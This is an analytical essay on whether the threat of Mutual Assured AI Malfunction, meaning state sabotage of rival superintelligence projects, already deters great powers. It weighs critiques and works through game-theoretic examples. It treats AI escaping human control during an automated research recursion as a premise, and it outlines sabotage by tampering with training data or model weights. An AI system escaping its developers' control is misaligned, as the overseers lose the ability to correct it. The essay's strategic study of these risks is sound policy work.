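# Whether the threat of mutual sabotage already deters the leading AI powers

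## The claim that rival states can already sabotage each other's AI projects

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the theory that, as artificial intelligence comes to decide national power, powerful states will sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate them through AI. According to the theory, a state that understands this will not try. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear condition in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

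*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) introduced the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Their subject is superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. MAIM is the part of their strategy that deals with great powers; the rest concerns terrorists and economic competitiveness.

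Hendrycks and his co-authors were arguing against a proposal that circulated in the United States in 2024 for an "AI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build superintelligence before anyone else and so let the country dictate terms. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), the 2025 post that announced their paper, Hendrycks called such a project ill-advised because rival states would sabotage it.

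*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that MAIM already holds, without a treaty or any special effort. According to its abstract, MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in", and a later part of the paper is titled "MAIM Is the Default Regime".

### The premises

The argument begins with the premise that a rival state's superintelligence would threaten the survival of everyone else, whether the state kept control of the system or lost it.

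The fear of losing control centres on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and design their successors without human researchers. Hendrycks gave rough numbers in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He said a leading company with perhaps 200 researchers could run 100,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working around the clock at 100 times human speed. He added that the three most cited AI researchers all think people might lose control of such a process.

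The other half of the dilemma rests on weapons that a superintelligence might invent. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could, for example, wreck a rival's critical infrastructure through a sudden cyberattack, but the rival's nuclear arsenal would still work. Under a strategic monopoly, the arsenal would no longer protect the rival, because AI had found its submarines and mobile launchers or made missile defence effective. A country that still has a working nuclear deterrent after its rival's breakthrough is in serious trouble, but its survival is not obviously at stake. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks grants that complete power over the world probably requires undermining MAD, which he calls "a high bar". The premise therefore depends on how strongly a government believes that AI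 could do this.

The next premise is a prediction that threatened states will act. On this view, a government facing permanent insecurity will accept the dangers of sabotage as the lesser evil. This premise is the least technical and the hardest to check in advance. A government would have to decide, on incomplete intelligence, that a nuclear-armed rival's project had become more dangerous than attacking it.

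Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that AI projects are easy to spy on and easy to disable. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that nobody could build a trillion-dollar datacenter in the desert without satellites detecting it, or remove several hundred top researchers from public life without attracting attention. In his view, a single undisclosed software flaw in the messaging service Slack would expose the internal discussions of xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He also pointed to the many Chinese nationals among their top researchers. He did not accuse them of spying, but he thought they could be extorted through their families. An attacker could disable a datacenter without touching it by knocking out the power plant beside it. Hendrycks and his co-authors think burying the whole installation would cost too much and take too long.

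They conclude that a state seeking a monopoly must expect its project to fail before completion. They write that no treaty is necessary so long as states collectively recognise their situation.

That last condition matters more than its place in the argument suggests. If the premises are true, they support a forecast that rivals will attack a bid for dominance, but they do not by themselves show that nobody will make one. A state considering a bid is deterred only if it expects the attack, believes the attack would succeed, and would rather give up the bid than see it fail.

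*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible attacks as an escalation ladder, a series of steps from mild to severe. The mildest is espionage. The next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with the training data, the model weights (a trained AI system's learned numbers) or chip factories, so that the finished system performs poorly for no clear reason. If that fails, a state may turn to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, and then to missile strikes on datacenters, which the paper considers probably unnecessary. The most severe step is wider hostilities, including threats against assets unrelated to AI. The paper calls any attack on a rival's AI project, whether by covert tampering or by missile, a "maiming attack".

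### What deterrence requires

To deter someone is to persuade them not to do something by making them expect that it will go badly. Strategists usually name three conditions for deterrence. The state making the threat must have the capability to carry it out. It must be willing to do so, even when the time comes and the consequences are plain. It must also communicate the threat, so that the other side knows which act will trigger it (the red line) and believes that the response will follow. A threat is credible if the target believes the state is both able and willing to carry it out. Because deterrence depends on what the target believes, a bluff can work, and a real capability deters nobody if the target has never heard of it or does not expect anyone to use it.

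Threats can deter in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as a good lock discourages a burglar. Deterrence by punishment adds a penalty beyond failure, as a prison sentence does. Let V be what a state expects to gain from superintelligence, C what it spends on the attempt, and p the chance that rivals defeat the project. The attempt's expected value is (1 − p)V − C. Denial lowers this value by raising p, while punishment lowers it by subtracting a further penalty.

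MAIM relies mainly on denial, since the threatened loss is the loss of the project. Its own premises weaken this kind of deterrence by making V enormous, because the prize is supposed to be command over every other state. If a government values success at a hundred times what the attempt costs, the attempt looks worthwhile until p passes 99 per cent. The high stakes that give rivals a reason to sabotage the project therefore also give the leader a reason to take the risk. This calculation leaves out a great deal, above all the damage from open conflict at higher levels of escalation, where denial turns into punishment. Still, it shows why even a fairly high chance of successful sabotage is not enough to deter the leader.

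Nuclear deterrence works mostly by threatening punishment. Under MAD, a state that strikes first is destroyed too, because enough of the victim's weapons survive to retaliate. That retaliation follows an event nobody could miss. A maiming attack on an AI project has to come while the rival's research is still under way, because the threat may be worthless once the rival has a superintelligence. The attacker therefore has to act on a judgement of how far that research has got. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI deterrence does not resemble nuclear deterrence, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* concerns whether rivals could see enough to act in time.

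Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he uses the acronym MAIM largely "to allude to" MAD and that there are many differences. He said both involve shared vulnerability, and he gave electricity grids as another example. China could take down an American power grid without great difficulty, he said, but it refrains because the United States would probably do the same in return.

The grid example supports him on one point, since it shows states that can badly hurt each other holding back. But they are holding back from sabotage. If the same logic governed datacenters, Washington and Beijing might each leave the other's AI projects alone for fear of losing their own, and both would go on building. Mutual vulnerability can discourage sabotage as easily as it discourages a bid for dominance, and which of the two it discourages depends on how each government ranks the dangers.

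### How the authors describe the present

*Superintelligence Strategy* is inconsistent about whether MAIM exists today. The abstract makes the strongest claim, that MAIM "already describes" the strategic situation. In the executive summary, Hendrycks and colleagues write that "we are already approaching" a dynamic like MAD, then call it a "potentially stable" regime that could require care to maintain. The introduction says that a parallel form of deterrence "could emerge". A figure caption describes the regime in the present tense, but only "Once MAIM is common knowledge", and the questions and answers say that it "may soon exist".

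They were more cautious elsewhere that month. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, in Time, forecasts that MAIM will become the default regime "as nations wake up to this possibility". In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, about two weeks after the paper appeared, Hendrycks said that he was describing "where the world might be at later". He did not claim that China was discussing anything of the sort, and he doubted that it was considering the idea. He expected this to change as decision makers came to accept what Schmidt calls the San Francisco school, the view that AI is very powerful and that mass automation could come this decade.

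Most of these statements are consistent if the vulnerability exists now and deterrence will follow when governments notice it. That is probably the intended meaning, and it fits the caption about common knowledge. But common knowledge requires each side to know the situation, know that the other side knows it, and so on. By Hendrycks's own account, one of the two principal states was not thinking in these terms in March 2025. On this reading, the abstract was premature when it was written, whatever has happened since.

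The paper's wording on sabotage changed between versions. The executive summary that Hendrycks reproduced in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* at the March release has states that "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the revision of 14 April 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues have states "threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The March wording describes attacks, which, if frequent, would mean that deterrence has failed or that nobody has tried it. The April wording describes threats, which don't have to be carried out if they work.

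The other substitution, "destabilizing" for "competing", narrows the target. Every American and Chinese AI company is competing, so a threat against competing projects would have no usable red line. A threat against destabilizing projects could have one if both sides agreed on what counts as destabilizing. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues roughly where he would draw it. He thought expert-level ability in virology would worry a superpower mainly because terrorists might get hold of it, and he did not expect it to provoke sabotage between states. AI that could make the oceans transparent and expose nuclear submarines might provoke it.

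Despite the revision, the April abstract still defines MAIM as a regime in which a bid for dominance "is met with preventive sabotage by rivals". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which introduced the paper in March, says both that rivals would "likely threaten or employ" sabotage and that the threat alone could be sufficient.

### Four things "already exists" could mean

Because the wording shifts, evidence for one version of the claim can easily pass as evidence for another. There are at least four versions.

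1. Mutual vulnerability. Each side is able to do serious damage to the other's AI projects, whether or not anyone is deterred. This is a question about computer security, power supplies, missiles and the number of datacenters. Hendrycks's own picture of it is lopsided. He told Frazier and colleagues that the United States is "basically an open book" to Chinese intelligence, and in the same answer he said that it would make sense for the United States to get better at spying on foreign projects and to develop cyberattacks against them. If one side can see and strike and the other must still learn how, the vulnerability is real but not yet mutual.

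2. A motive. Governments believe that a rival's superintelligence is close enough, and dangerous enough, to justify attacking a nuclear power's industry. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* Hendrycks writes that rival states will soon be fully aware of the threat "if they aren't already", which leaves the present open. A government could be able to cripple a foreign datacenter and have no wish to, because it doubts that superintelligence is possible or expects to catch up by spending more.

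3. A threat that both sides recognise. Some government has made it known, in public or in private, that it will attack an AI project that crosses a certain line, and the other side takes this seriously. Official doctrine, diplomatic messages or credible reports of warnings would all count as evidence. Ordinary cyber-espionage would not, since states spy on each other's industries for many reasons and usually hope that nobody notices.

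4. Actual restraint. A state slows, shrinks or abandons a project because it expects sabotage. The default claim needs this one if it is to be a claim about deterrence, and it is also the hardest to observe. A country that holds back may lack chips or money, or may fear losing control of its own systems. The absence of sabotage is ambiguous too. A reader of the Center for AI Safety newsletter, citing the writer Robert Wright, remarked that a rational adversary of the United States should by then have begun its attacks, and wondered whether its spies were doing well enough to make them unnecessary. The quiet would also fit an adversary that does not believe in superintelligence, or one that fears retaliation.

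The four do not form a strict sequence. A state that is not vulnerable might still restrain itself because it fears an attack its rival could not carry out. The more likely mismatch is widespread vulnerability without restraint, and a word such as "already" makes that easy to miss.

### The description and the proposal

Much of the paper is advice on how to strengthen MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to communicate their escalation ladders clearly, build datacenters far from cities so that an attack on a power plant does not cut off residents' electricity, and make their datacenters more transparent to one another. In Time, they add that the United States "must make clear" that it will retaliate against destabilizing projects and should expand its cyberattack capabilities to do so. Varun Krovi, who runs the Center's lobbying arm, said in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *New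 proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation* that the paper is "not a theoretical exercise; it's a call to action".

Someone who agrees that datacenters are exposed may conclude that their owners should protect them, but Hendrycks recommends against trying very hard. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* he calls SL5, the top level on a common scale of AI security and the one meant to withstand the most capable states, a "remarkably daunting task" that is arguably much less crucial than keeping out terrorists and disloyal insiders. He told Frazier and colleagues that superpower-proof security would take many years, hurt American competitiveness and make relations less stable. There is a precedent for his position, since the nuclear powers at times limited their own defences and accepted inspection to keep deterrence steady. But it makes vulnerability partly a matter of policy, and if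 governments ignored his advice and hardened their projects, the claim that rivals can sabotage them would become less true.

By September 2025 the emphasis had moved towards MAIM as a proposal. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) summarises the paper as arguing that states would probably threaten to sabotage dangerous projects, and that "with the right set of stabilizing measures" this impulse could be redirected into MAIM. In that account, states have the impulse by default but have to build the deterrence regime.

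An otherwise admiring commenter on the release post complained that the paper kept presenting things its authors wanted as "inevitable to happen", in what looked like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. The complaint has some merit, and deterrence is unusual because such a prophecy could work. If enough officials in Washington and Beijing read that a bid for superintelligence will provoke sabotage, and believe it, the belief may begin to restrain them. For the same reason, the authors' confidence is not evidence that governments already recognise the threat. That evidence has to come from what governments say and do.

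## Deterrence theory and game models

Within weeks of the paper's release, critics of MAIM asked whether vulnerability to sabotage would be enough to deter anyone. Most of them borrowed ideas from nuclear strategy.

### Seven conditions

David Abecassis drew up a checklist in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. He based the list partly on the work of Michael Mazarr, who studies deterrence at RAND, an American research organisation. One state deters another when:

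1. the other state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line;
2. the deterring state can monitor the red line;
3. it can communicate the red line clearly;
4. the other state believes it has the capability to carry out its threat;
5. the other state believes it has the will;
6. the threatened cost outweighs what the other state stands to gain;
7. the other state responds to costs and benefits, even if it is not perfectly rational.

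Abecassis illustrates the framework with the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond, but the trigger is a large-scale military attack, which China could hardly launch by accident or pass off as something else.

AI research has no equally distinct trigger. In a post on X that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks suggested using the "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do fully automated AI research. He expected a recursion to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. Abecassis thinks it could go faster. He also thinks a state that waits for a recursion has left its response to the last possible moment, because a system that writes software on its own is only a small step from one that builds a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. A rival can also approach the threshold in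 small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. AI development suits this tactic because each model speeds up researchers a little more than the one before.

A line drawn early enough to be safe would also cover some of the ordinary commercial work that Hendrycks wants states to continue. A company that trains a model to be the best programmer in the world will probably also improve its ability to do AI research, whether or not it means to. Developers cannot reliably predict how capable the next model will be, and they often make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools.

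Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Courts likewise enforce laws that depend on words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would not work, but they think governments could begin with a rough one and make it more precise through talks.

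Vagueness can deter, but in the cases cited as evidence, the uncertainty is about how severe a response a given amount of damage will bring. A state that attacks a power grid knows that it has done something hostile. Similarly, an attack on Taiwan would be unmistakable, and only the response is ambiguous. A company training a better programming model, however, may have no idea that Beijing considers its work a threat.

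Abecassis doubts the threat of sabotage as well as its trigger. He expects sabotage to delay a project but rarely stop it, partly because developers who notice damage can restore an earlier saved version of the model. A delay is a weak deterrent for a government that believes it is competing for permanent security. He argues that the threat would have to extend to assets unrelated to AI to outweigh that prize, which would make it deterrence by punishment and carry a much higher risk of war.

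He finds the last condition more reassuring. Leaders are often cautious, and one who faced a high chance of losing an enormous investment might turn down a gamble that looked favourable. But leaders sometimes take wild risks when they think disaster is approaching. Private companies are a further complication because a government may let them press ahead for fear of losing the race if it interferes.

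Barnett and Scher (2025), two of Abecassis's colleagues at MIRI, took a more favourable view of the technical conditions. Their *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a scenario called "Threat of Sabotage", which resembles MAIM. They think it stays stable only if states can see into each other's projects and sabotage them, and that both conditions probably hold now, while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. Yet they place the present world closer to another scenario, "Light-Touch", in which governments mostly leave AI companies alone, and they see the regime of threats as something that might come later.

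### Seven contrasts with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made their case through a comparison with mutual assured destruction. They name seven features that make nuclear retaliation nearly certain, and conclude that AI lacks four of them and that it is "unclear" whether AI has the other three. The right-hand column below adds a separate question, whether a threat to sabotage a project before it succeeds needs the feature, which became important when Hendrycks replied.

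| What makes MAD work | The AI case | Does a threat of early sabotage need it? |
|---|---|---|
| A launch is a clear red line | No. Progress is gradual and has no equivalent of a launch | Yes |
| The victim sees the attack coming | No. States might hide or disperse projects, and outsiders struggle to judge what a system can do | Yes |
| The victim knows who attacked | No. Advanced AI could imitate another country's methods | Not to stop a project, but probably to send a warning |
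| Forces survive to retaliate | Unclear | No, though the saboteur must keep its access until it acts |
| Retaliation almost certainly works | Unclear. Owners can rebuild datacenters or move training elsewhere | Yes, since the sabotage has to work |
| The weapons do not act on their own | Unclear. People might lose control of an AI | No. The danger gives rivals another motive to attack |
| Both sides understand all this | No, as of April 2025 | Yes |

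The comparison also affects how willing a state would be to attack, because the saboteur would be striking first. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the target can deter this too. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a Chinese government planning to disable an American AI project would have to weigh the risk of American superintelligence against the risk of nuclear war. They note that Washington could deliberately raise the risk of nuclear war by committing in advance to massive retaliation, while hardening its projects and hiding their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements.

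### Pre-emption in place of retaliation

Hendrycks and Khoja answered in September 2025 that critics were judging MAIM by the standards of a different kind of deterrence. Under MAIM, states disrupt a superintelligence project once they see it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Strategists usually reserve "pre-emption" for striking an enemy who is about to strike, and would call most maiming attacks preventive.

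On this view, MAIM does not require a force that can survive an attack and retaliate. It does not require attribution either, because a builder that expects sabotage has a reason to hesitate even if it will never learn who was responsible. A reader defending MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's post made a similar point, saying that the critics were picturing AI systems attacking countries, whereas MAIM concerns countries attacking AI projects.

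The reply resolves two of the seven differences, attribution and surviving forces. It makes some of the others more important, because a state that acts first has to be right about the project and confident that its attack will work.

Secrecy makes sabotage harder to use as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to climb the escalation ladder slowly, so that mild sabotage shows a rival how worried they are. They say that if all other communication fails, early escalation itself communicates that a line has been crossed. But the mildest sabotage on the ladder is covert tampering, which engineers would probably put down to a bad training run. To use an attack as a warning, the attacker has to let the victim know that it happened, who carried it out and why, which exposes the attacker to the retaliation that secrecy would have avoided.

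In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects to the idea of pre-emption itself, arguing that it reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Peace then depended on neither superpower being able to strike first and escape destruction, whereas MAIM would have each power stand ready to strike first.

### What Hendrycks and Khoja call the default

In the same reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say their recommendations (escalation ladders, talks about red lines, inspections and restraint in hardening datacenters) are meant to turn "the default regime of unstructured preemption into a more stable deterrence dynamic". This may concede the point in dispute, because in the March paper the deterrence regime was itself the default.

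The sentence can be read more charitably. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, so perhaps unstructured pre-emption is a crude form of deterrence, and the word "more" is consistent with that. A builder who expects rivals to attack without warning might well hesitate.

Other passages in the reply fit the gentler reading poorly. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if states are rational and "cooperative measures are not implemented, escalation is unavoidable". If the threat of sabotage already restrained builders, rational states would not need cooperative measures to avoid escalation. They also accept that governments do not yet widely see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, and they expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger. Their evidence about the present concerns capability. They argue that spies need little excuse to watch foreign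 AI companies, and military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on datacenters. This is plausible and supports mutual vulnerability, but it does not show that any government has decided to carry out such attacks, or that any builder believes one would.

### A threat worth carrying out that still fails to deter

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a threat of sabotage can be rational and the builder can still rationally ignore it. In this example, State A is considering building a superintelligence, and its rival, State B, is considering sabotaging the project.

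| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that A's project succeeds if nobody interferes | 0.5 |
| s | Chance that B's sabotage stops it | 0.6 |
| L | B's loss if A succeeds | 100 |
| G | A's gain if it succeeds | 100 |
| C | B's cost of attacking, including any retaliation | 20 |
| K | A's cost of being attacked, beyond losing the project | 30 |
| d | Chance that B detects the project in time | varies |
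| w | B's willingness to attack, as A judges it | varies |

B gains from attacking if s·q·L > C. Here s·q·L = 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30 and C = 20, so B would rather attack than let the project go on.

A does not know for certain that B will attack. It reckons with r = d·w, the chance that B both notices and acts. If A gets nothing from restraint, it races when

(1 − r·s)·q·G − r·K > 0.

With r = 0.6, this comes to 0.64 × 50 − 18 = +14, and A races. With r = 0.9, it comes to 0.46 × 50 − 27 = −4, and A holds back. The break-even point is r = 0.83, so if B has less than an 83 per cent chance of detecting the project, A races even when it is sure that B would attack if it did.

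When r is between 0.6 and 0.83, A's project is vulnerable and B's threat to attack it is credible, but A is not deterred. This is because B is deciding whether to attack a project it has already found, while A is deciding whether to start one that B might never find. The evidence on s, d and w comes from computer security, intelligence and the history of preventive attack.

Punishment can fill the gap only within limits. At r = 0.6, A would hold back if K, the additional harm it suffers from an attack, rose above 53. But an attack that harmful will usually provoke a harsher response, and B no longer gains by attacking once its cost, C, passes 30. Weaker sabotage also undermines the threat. If s falls below 0.4, B does not gain by carrying it out even at the original cost.

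Deterrence is mutual only if the inequalities hold for both A and B, and a failure for one can cause a failure for the other. Suppose that r is 0.9 for A's project but 0.6 for B's, because A's laboratories are easier to spy on. By the inequalities alone, B races and A does not. But once B races, restraint is no longer worth 0 to A, because A may end up facing B's superintelligence. Suppose A thinks there is even a 5 per cent chance of this, with a loss of 100, and that racing would remove the chance. Restraint is then worth −5 and racing −4, so A races too.

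The example leaves out risk aversion, which would help deterrence, as well as repeated encounters and private companies with their own aims. It also includes only two states. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia, whose weak AI programme gives it little to lose from retaliation in kind. Russia might also prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A third state like that would raise the chance of attack without being open to the same threat.

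### Whether a lead threatens survival

Setting L and G to 100 assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate everyone else. Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons to doubt this. In early 2025 they put China about six months behind the United States, with capabilities growing at a manageable pace, so perhaps no sudden jump will open a large gap. China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. And a state could probably harden its nuclear forces enough to keep a credible second strike. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that states can isolate nuclear command systems completely from outside networks, and that even exotic attacks, such as swarms of tiny drones jamming missile launchers, would probably leave dozens of warheads usable.

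Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a gap of months could become enormous during an intelligence recursion. They quote Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, on turning a temporary lead into a lasting advantage, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on doing a decade's research in a year or a month. They argue that governments cannot stake their security on the hope that these companies are wrong, and that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

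Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge more slowly and unevenly, through many small steps. He thinks fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for raw intelligence to yield quick results, and discoveries take years to test and manufacture. If so, no single moment will give one country the chance to impose its will on the rest. He adds that perceptions matter as much as reality, and that a sharp threshold, if one appeared, could change everything.

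Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the danger comes from the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, which leads states to race. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to whatever military capabilities a rival's AI produces, so that it could survive coming second, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Karl Mueller had already written RAND's 2025 commentary on MAIM with Mazarr and Iskander Rehman, so Mueller's and Mazarr's essays are best read as one school of thought rather than as independent assessments.

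Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, leave open whether superintelligence would let a state disarm a nuclear power. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks a nuclear power could defeat such attempts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also cite writers who compare humans speculating about this to gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. They add that even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

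Nobody can settle this by argument, but MAIM does not depend on it alone, because higher stakes give both the builder more reason to build and the saboteur more reason to attack. If L and G are equal in the example, B's threat is worth carrying out only when the stakes exceed 67. At r = 0.6, A holds back only when they are below 56, so no level of stakes satisfies both conditions. At r = 0.9, the threat works when the stakes are between 67 and 117 and fails above that. With equal stakes, such a range exists only if r·s is greater than C/(C + K), which is 0.4 here and does not depend on the stakes. The likelihood that sabotage comes and succeeds therefore matters more than how much is at stake.

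MAIM is more likely to work if states fear a rival's superintelligence more than they want their own. With L still at 100 and G at 50, A holds back even at r = 0.6, and B's threat is as credible as before. Hendrycks's emphasis on loss of control supports this assumption, since a government that thinks a superintelligence might escape its makers has more to fear from a rival's project and less to hope for from its own. Abecassis doubts that the powers are so easily satisfied. China openly aims to match or surpass the United States in science and technology, and Americans have their own reasons for wanting a lead.

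### Losing a programme or giving it up

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised an objection that applies even when sabotage is likely to work. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that halting AI development would involve "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", since in both cases the state loses its programme. A government that continues and is sabotaged is therefore no worse off than if it had halted, which would have ended its programme for certain, and its rivals may not stop it.

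This is the case where K is zero in the calculation, so the penalty term disappears and A races unless sabotage is certain. Real projects cost money, and a state would not start one that it was almost sure to lose, but the expense matters little for a prize of this size. If Rehman and his co-authors are right that K is close to zero, the default claim is much weaker.

Hendrycks and Khoja mainly answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop trying to build superintelligence. Growing interference would show that state how far others were prepared to go. If they reserved their severest threats for the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, it might choose safer ones. It would also have to spend money on protecting its datacenters that it could have spent on research. If it rejected every approach and kept hardening its sites, other states would know it did not intend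 to stop and could consider "sober next steps". In practice, though, Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect any state to carry on under this pressure.

Most of that argument concerns the policy's benefits, not whether the threat deters. The unnamed next steps contribute more to deterrence because they make being attacked worse than giving up. But they are a form of punishment, and they lead towards wider hostilities, which the builder would have its own means of deterring.

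Hendrycks and Khoja offer a better answer in the same passage, though they do not press it. They would attach the threat to particular methods and leave the rest of AI development alone. A state that gives up a recursion then keeps its datacenters, its researchers and a profitable industry, some of which it may lose if it attempts one and suffers a serious attack. The RAND argument treats halting as the loss of the whole programme, so it applies fully only if the red line covers the whole programme. Where the line is narrow, K is above zero from the start. But the gentlest sabotage, which a rival would be most willing to use, would leave nearly everything else intact.

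Mazarr also restates the commentary's objection about timing. A builder that completes a superintelligence before its rivals strike may be able to prevent the strike, so a state that fears sabotage has a reason to hurry. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could lead to premature attacks, but they regard these as dangers of any race to superintelligence, whether or not states know about MAIM. This is a fair defence of their recommendations, but it weakens the claim that deterrence already works, because deterrence would be failing in a race where states attacked hastily and hurried to build.

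### Whether the threat can produce the information it depends on

Hendrycks and colleagues argue in the original paper that if a state cannot see what a rival is doing, it can use the threat of a maiming attack to demand inspections, so that it need not rely on espionage alone. Abecassis replies in the MIRI essay that this is circular, because a threat needs a red line that the threatening state can monitor. If the state needs inspections to monitor the line, it cannot use the threat to obtain them.

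He sees one way out, which is for a state to threaten something it can already observe, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, and demand inspections in return for leaving them alone. He says this appears to be unprecedented. Governments have good reason to resist blackmail, and the threatening state would have to be suspicious of any access it extorted.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe a gradual process that starts with espionage. States base a rough threat on what their spies can see. That threat gives both sides a reason to accept inspections, which then support more precise agreements. The process isn't circular, because the early threat and the later one rely on different information, but the early threat may be too weak. In the example, suppose that spying alone gives r = 0.6 and that inspections would raise it to 0.9. A can expect +14 from racing if it refuses inspections.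 If it accepts them, it has to give up the race and gets nothing, so it refuses. A state that means to race would accept inspections only if the espionage-based threat already deterred it, in which case B hardly needs them.

A government that does not intend to race has reason to fear that a nervous rival will attack by mistake, and an inspection would show that it is not racing. Refusing inspection would therefore be evidence of racing, and the rival could make refusal itself the red line. That would solve the problem of detection, because nobody can hide a refusal.

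The demand for transparency would make deterrence depend entirely on B's willingness to attack, though. B would be threatening to attack a nuclear power for turning inspectors away, without knowing whether there was anything to find. Suppose only half of the states that refuse are building a superintelligence. B's expected gain from attacking falls from 30 to 15, below its cost of 20, and A can work this out too. The demand works only if a refusal is strong evidence of a bid for dominance, and it is weak evidence while governments refuse inspections for ordinary reasons such as protecting trade secrets.

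### Published game models

Economists and philosophers have built formal models of the race to advanced AI. The two with the most detailed results on whether fear of disaster restrains a race support opposite conclusions, and neither includes sabotage between players.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses the word "preemption" as economists do, to mean getting in first, and not to mean an attack. Two players decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, with probability π, the system is safe and brings it a share 1 − S of a prize worth V. The other player gets the share S. With probability 1 − π the system is unsafe, and both suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. The payoffs are

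- for the leader, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I;
- for the follower, SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player prefers to lead as soon as the leader's payoff exceeds the follower's. The disaster term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the threshold V = I/((1 − 2S)π) does not depend on D. Making the disaster worse therefore does not delay deployment.

Tan compares this with the prize value at which deployment would be worthwhile in itself, (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which, unlike the first threshold, rises with D. If I = 10, π = 0.5, D = 100 and S = 0, a player deploys once the prize is worth 20, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 120. Doubling D raises the second threshold to 220 but leaves the first at 20. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

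The result depends on what happens to a player who waits. In Tan's model the rival deploys instead, with the same chance of disaster, so waiting protects nobody. For a nuclear standoff, he finds that a more terrible war does raise the threshold for starting one, because a player who does not strike survives. A working threat of sabotage would make the AI race more like the standoff, because a state that could stop its rival's project would have less to fear from waiting. Tan has therefore shown what a race looks like without effective sabotage, which leaves open whether sabotage could restrain one.

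One of his remedies is a penalty that falls only on the player who deploys, such as forfeiting a large deposit for releasing an uncertified system. Such a penalty does not cancel out, and it raises the threshold. A maiming attack would be a penalty of this kind, which suggests that it could raise the threshold too. Theft might also raise it. If the follower could copy enough of the winning system to secure a quarter of the prize, S would be 0.25 and the threshold in the example would double from 20 to 40. The reader who defended MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's post suggested that stealing a model should count as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between states, and the game model gives this idea some support.

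Hendrycks and Khoja expect inspections to stabilize the rivalry. In Tan's model, reliable monitoring does so only while neither player is close to AGI, unless the players have also agreed to share the prize. Without such an agreement, a player who learns near the end that its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find more room for restraint in their preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. The outcome depends on how far ahead one state is, how much more the winner gains than the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad losing control would be compared with the value of a safe victory. There are four possible situations: both states find it best to pause whatever the other does, both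 race, the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake, or each is willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

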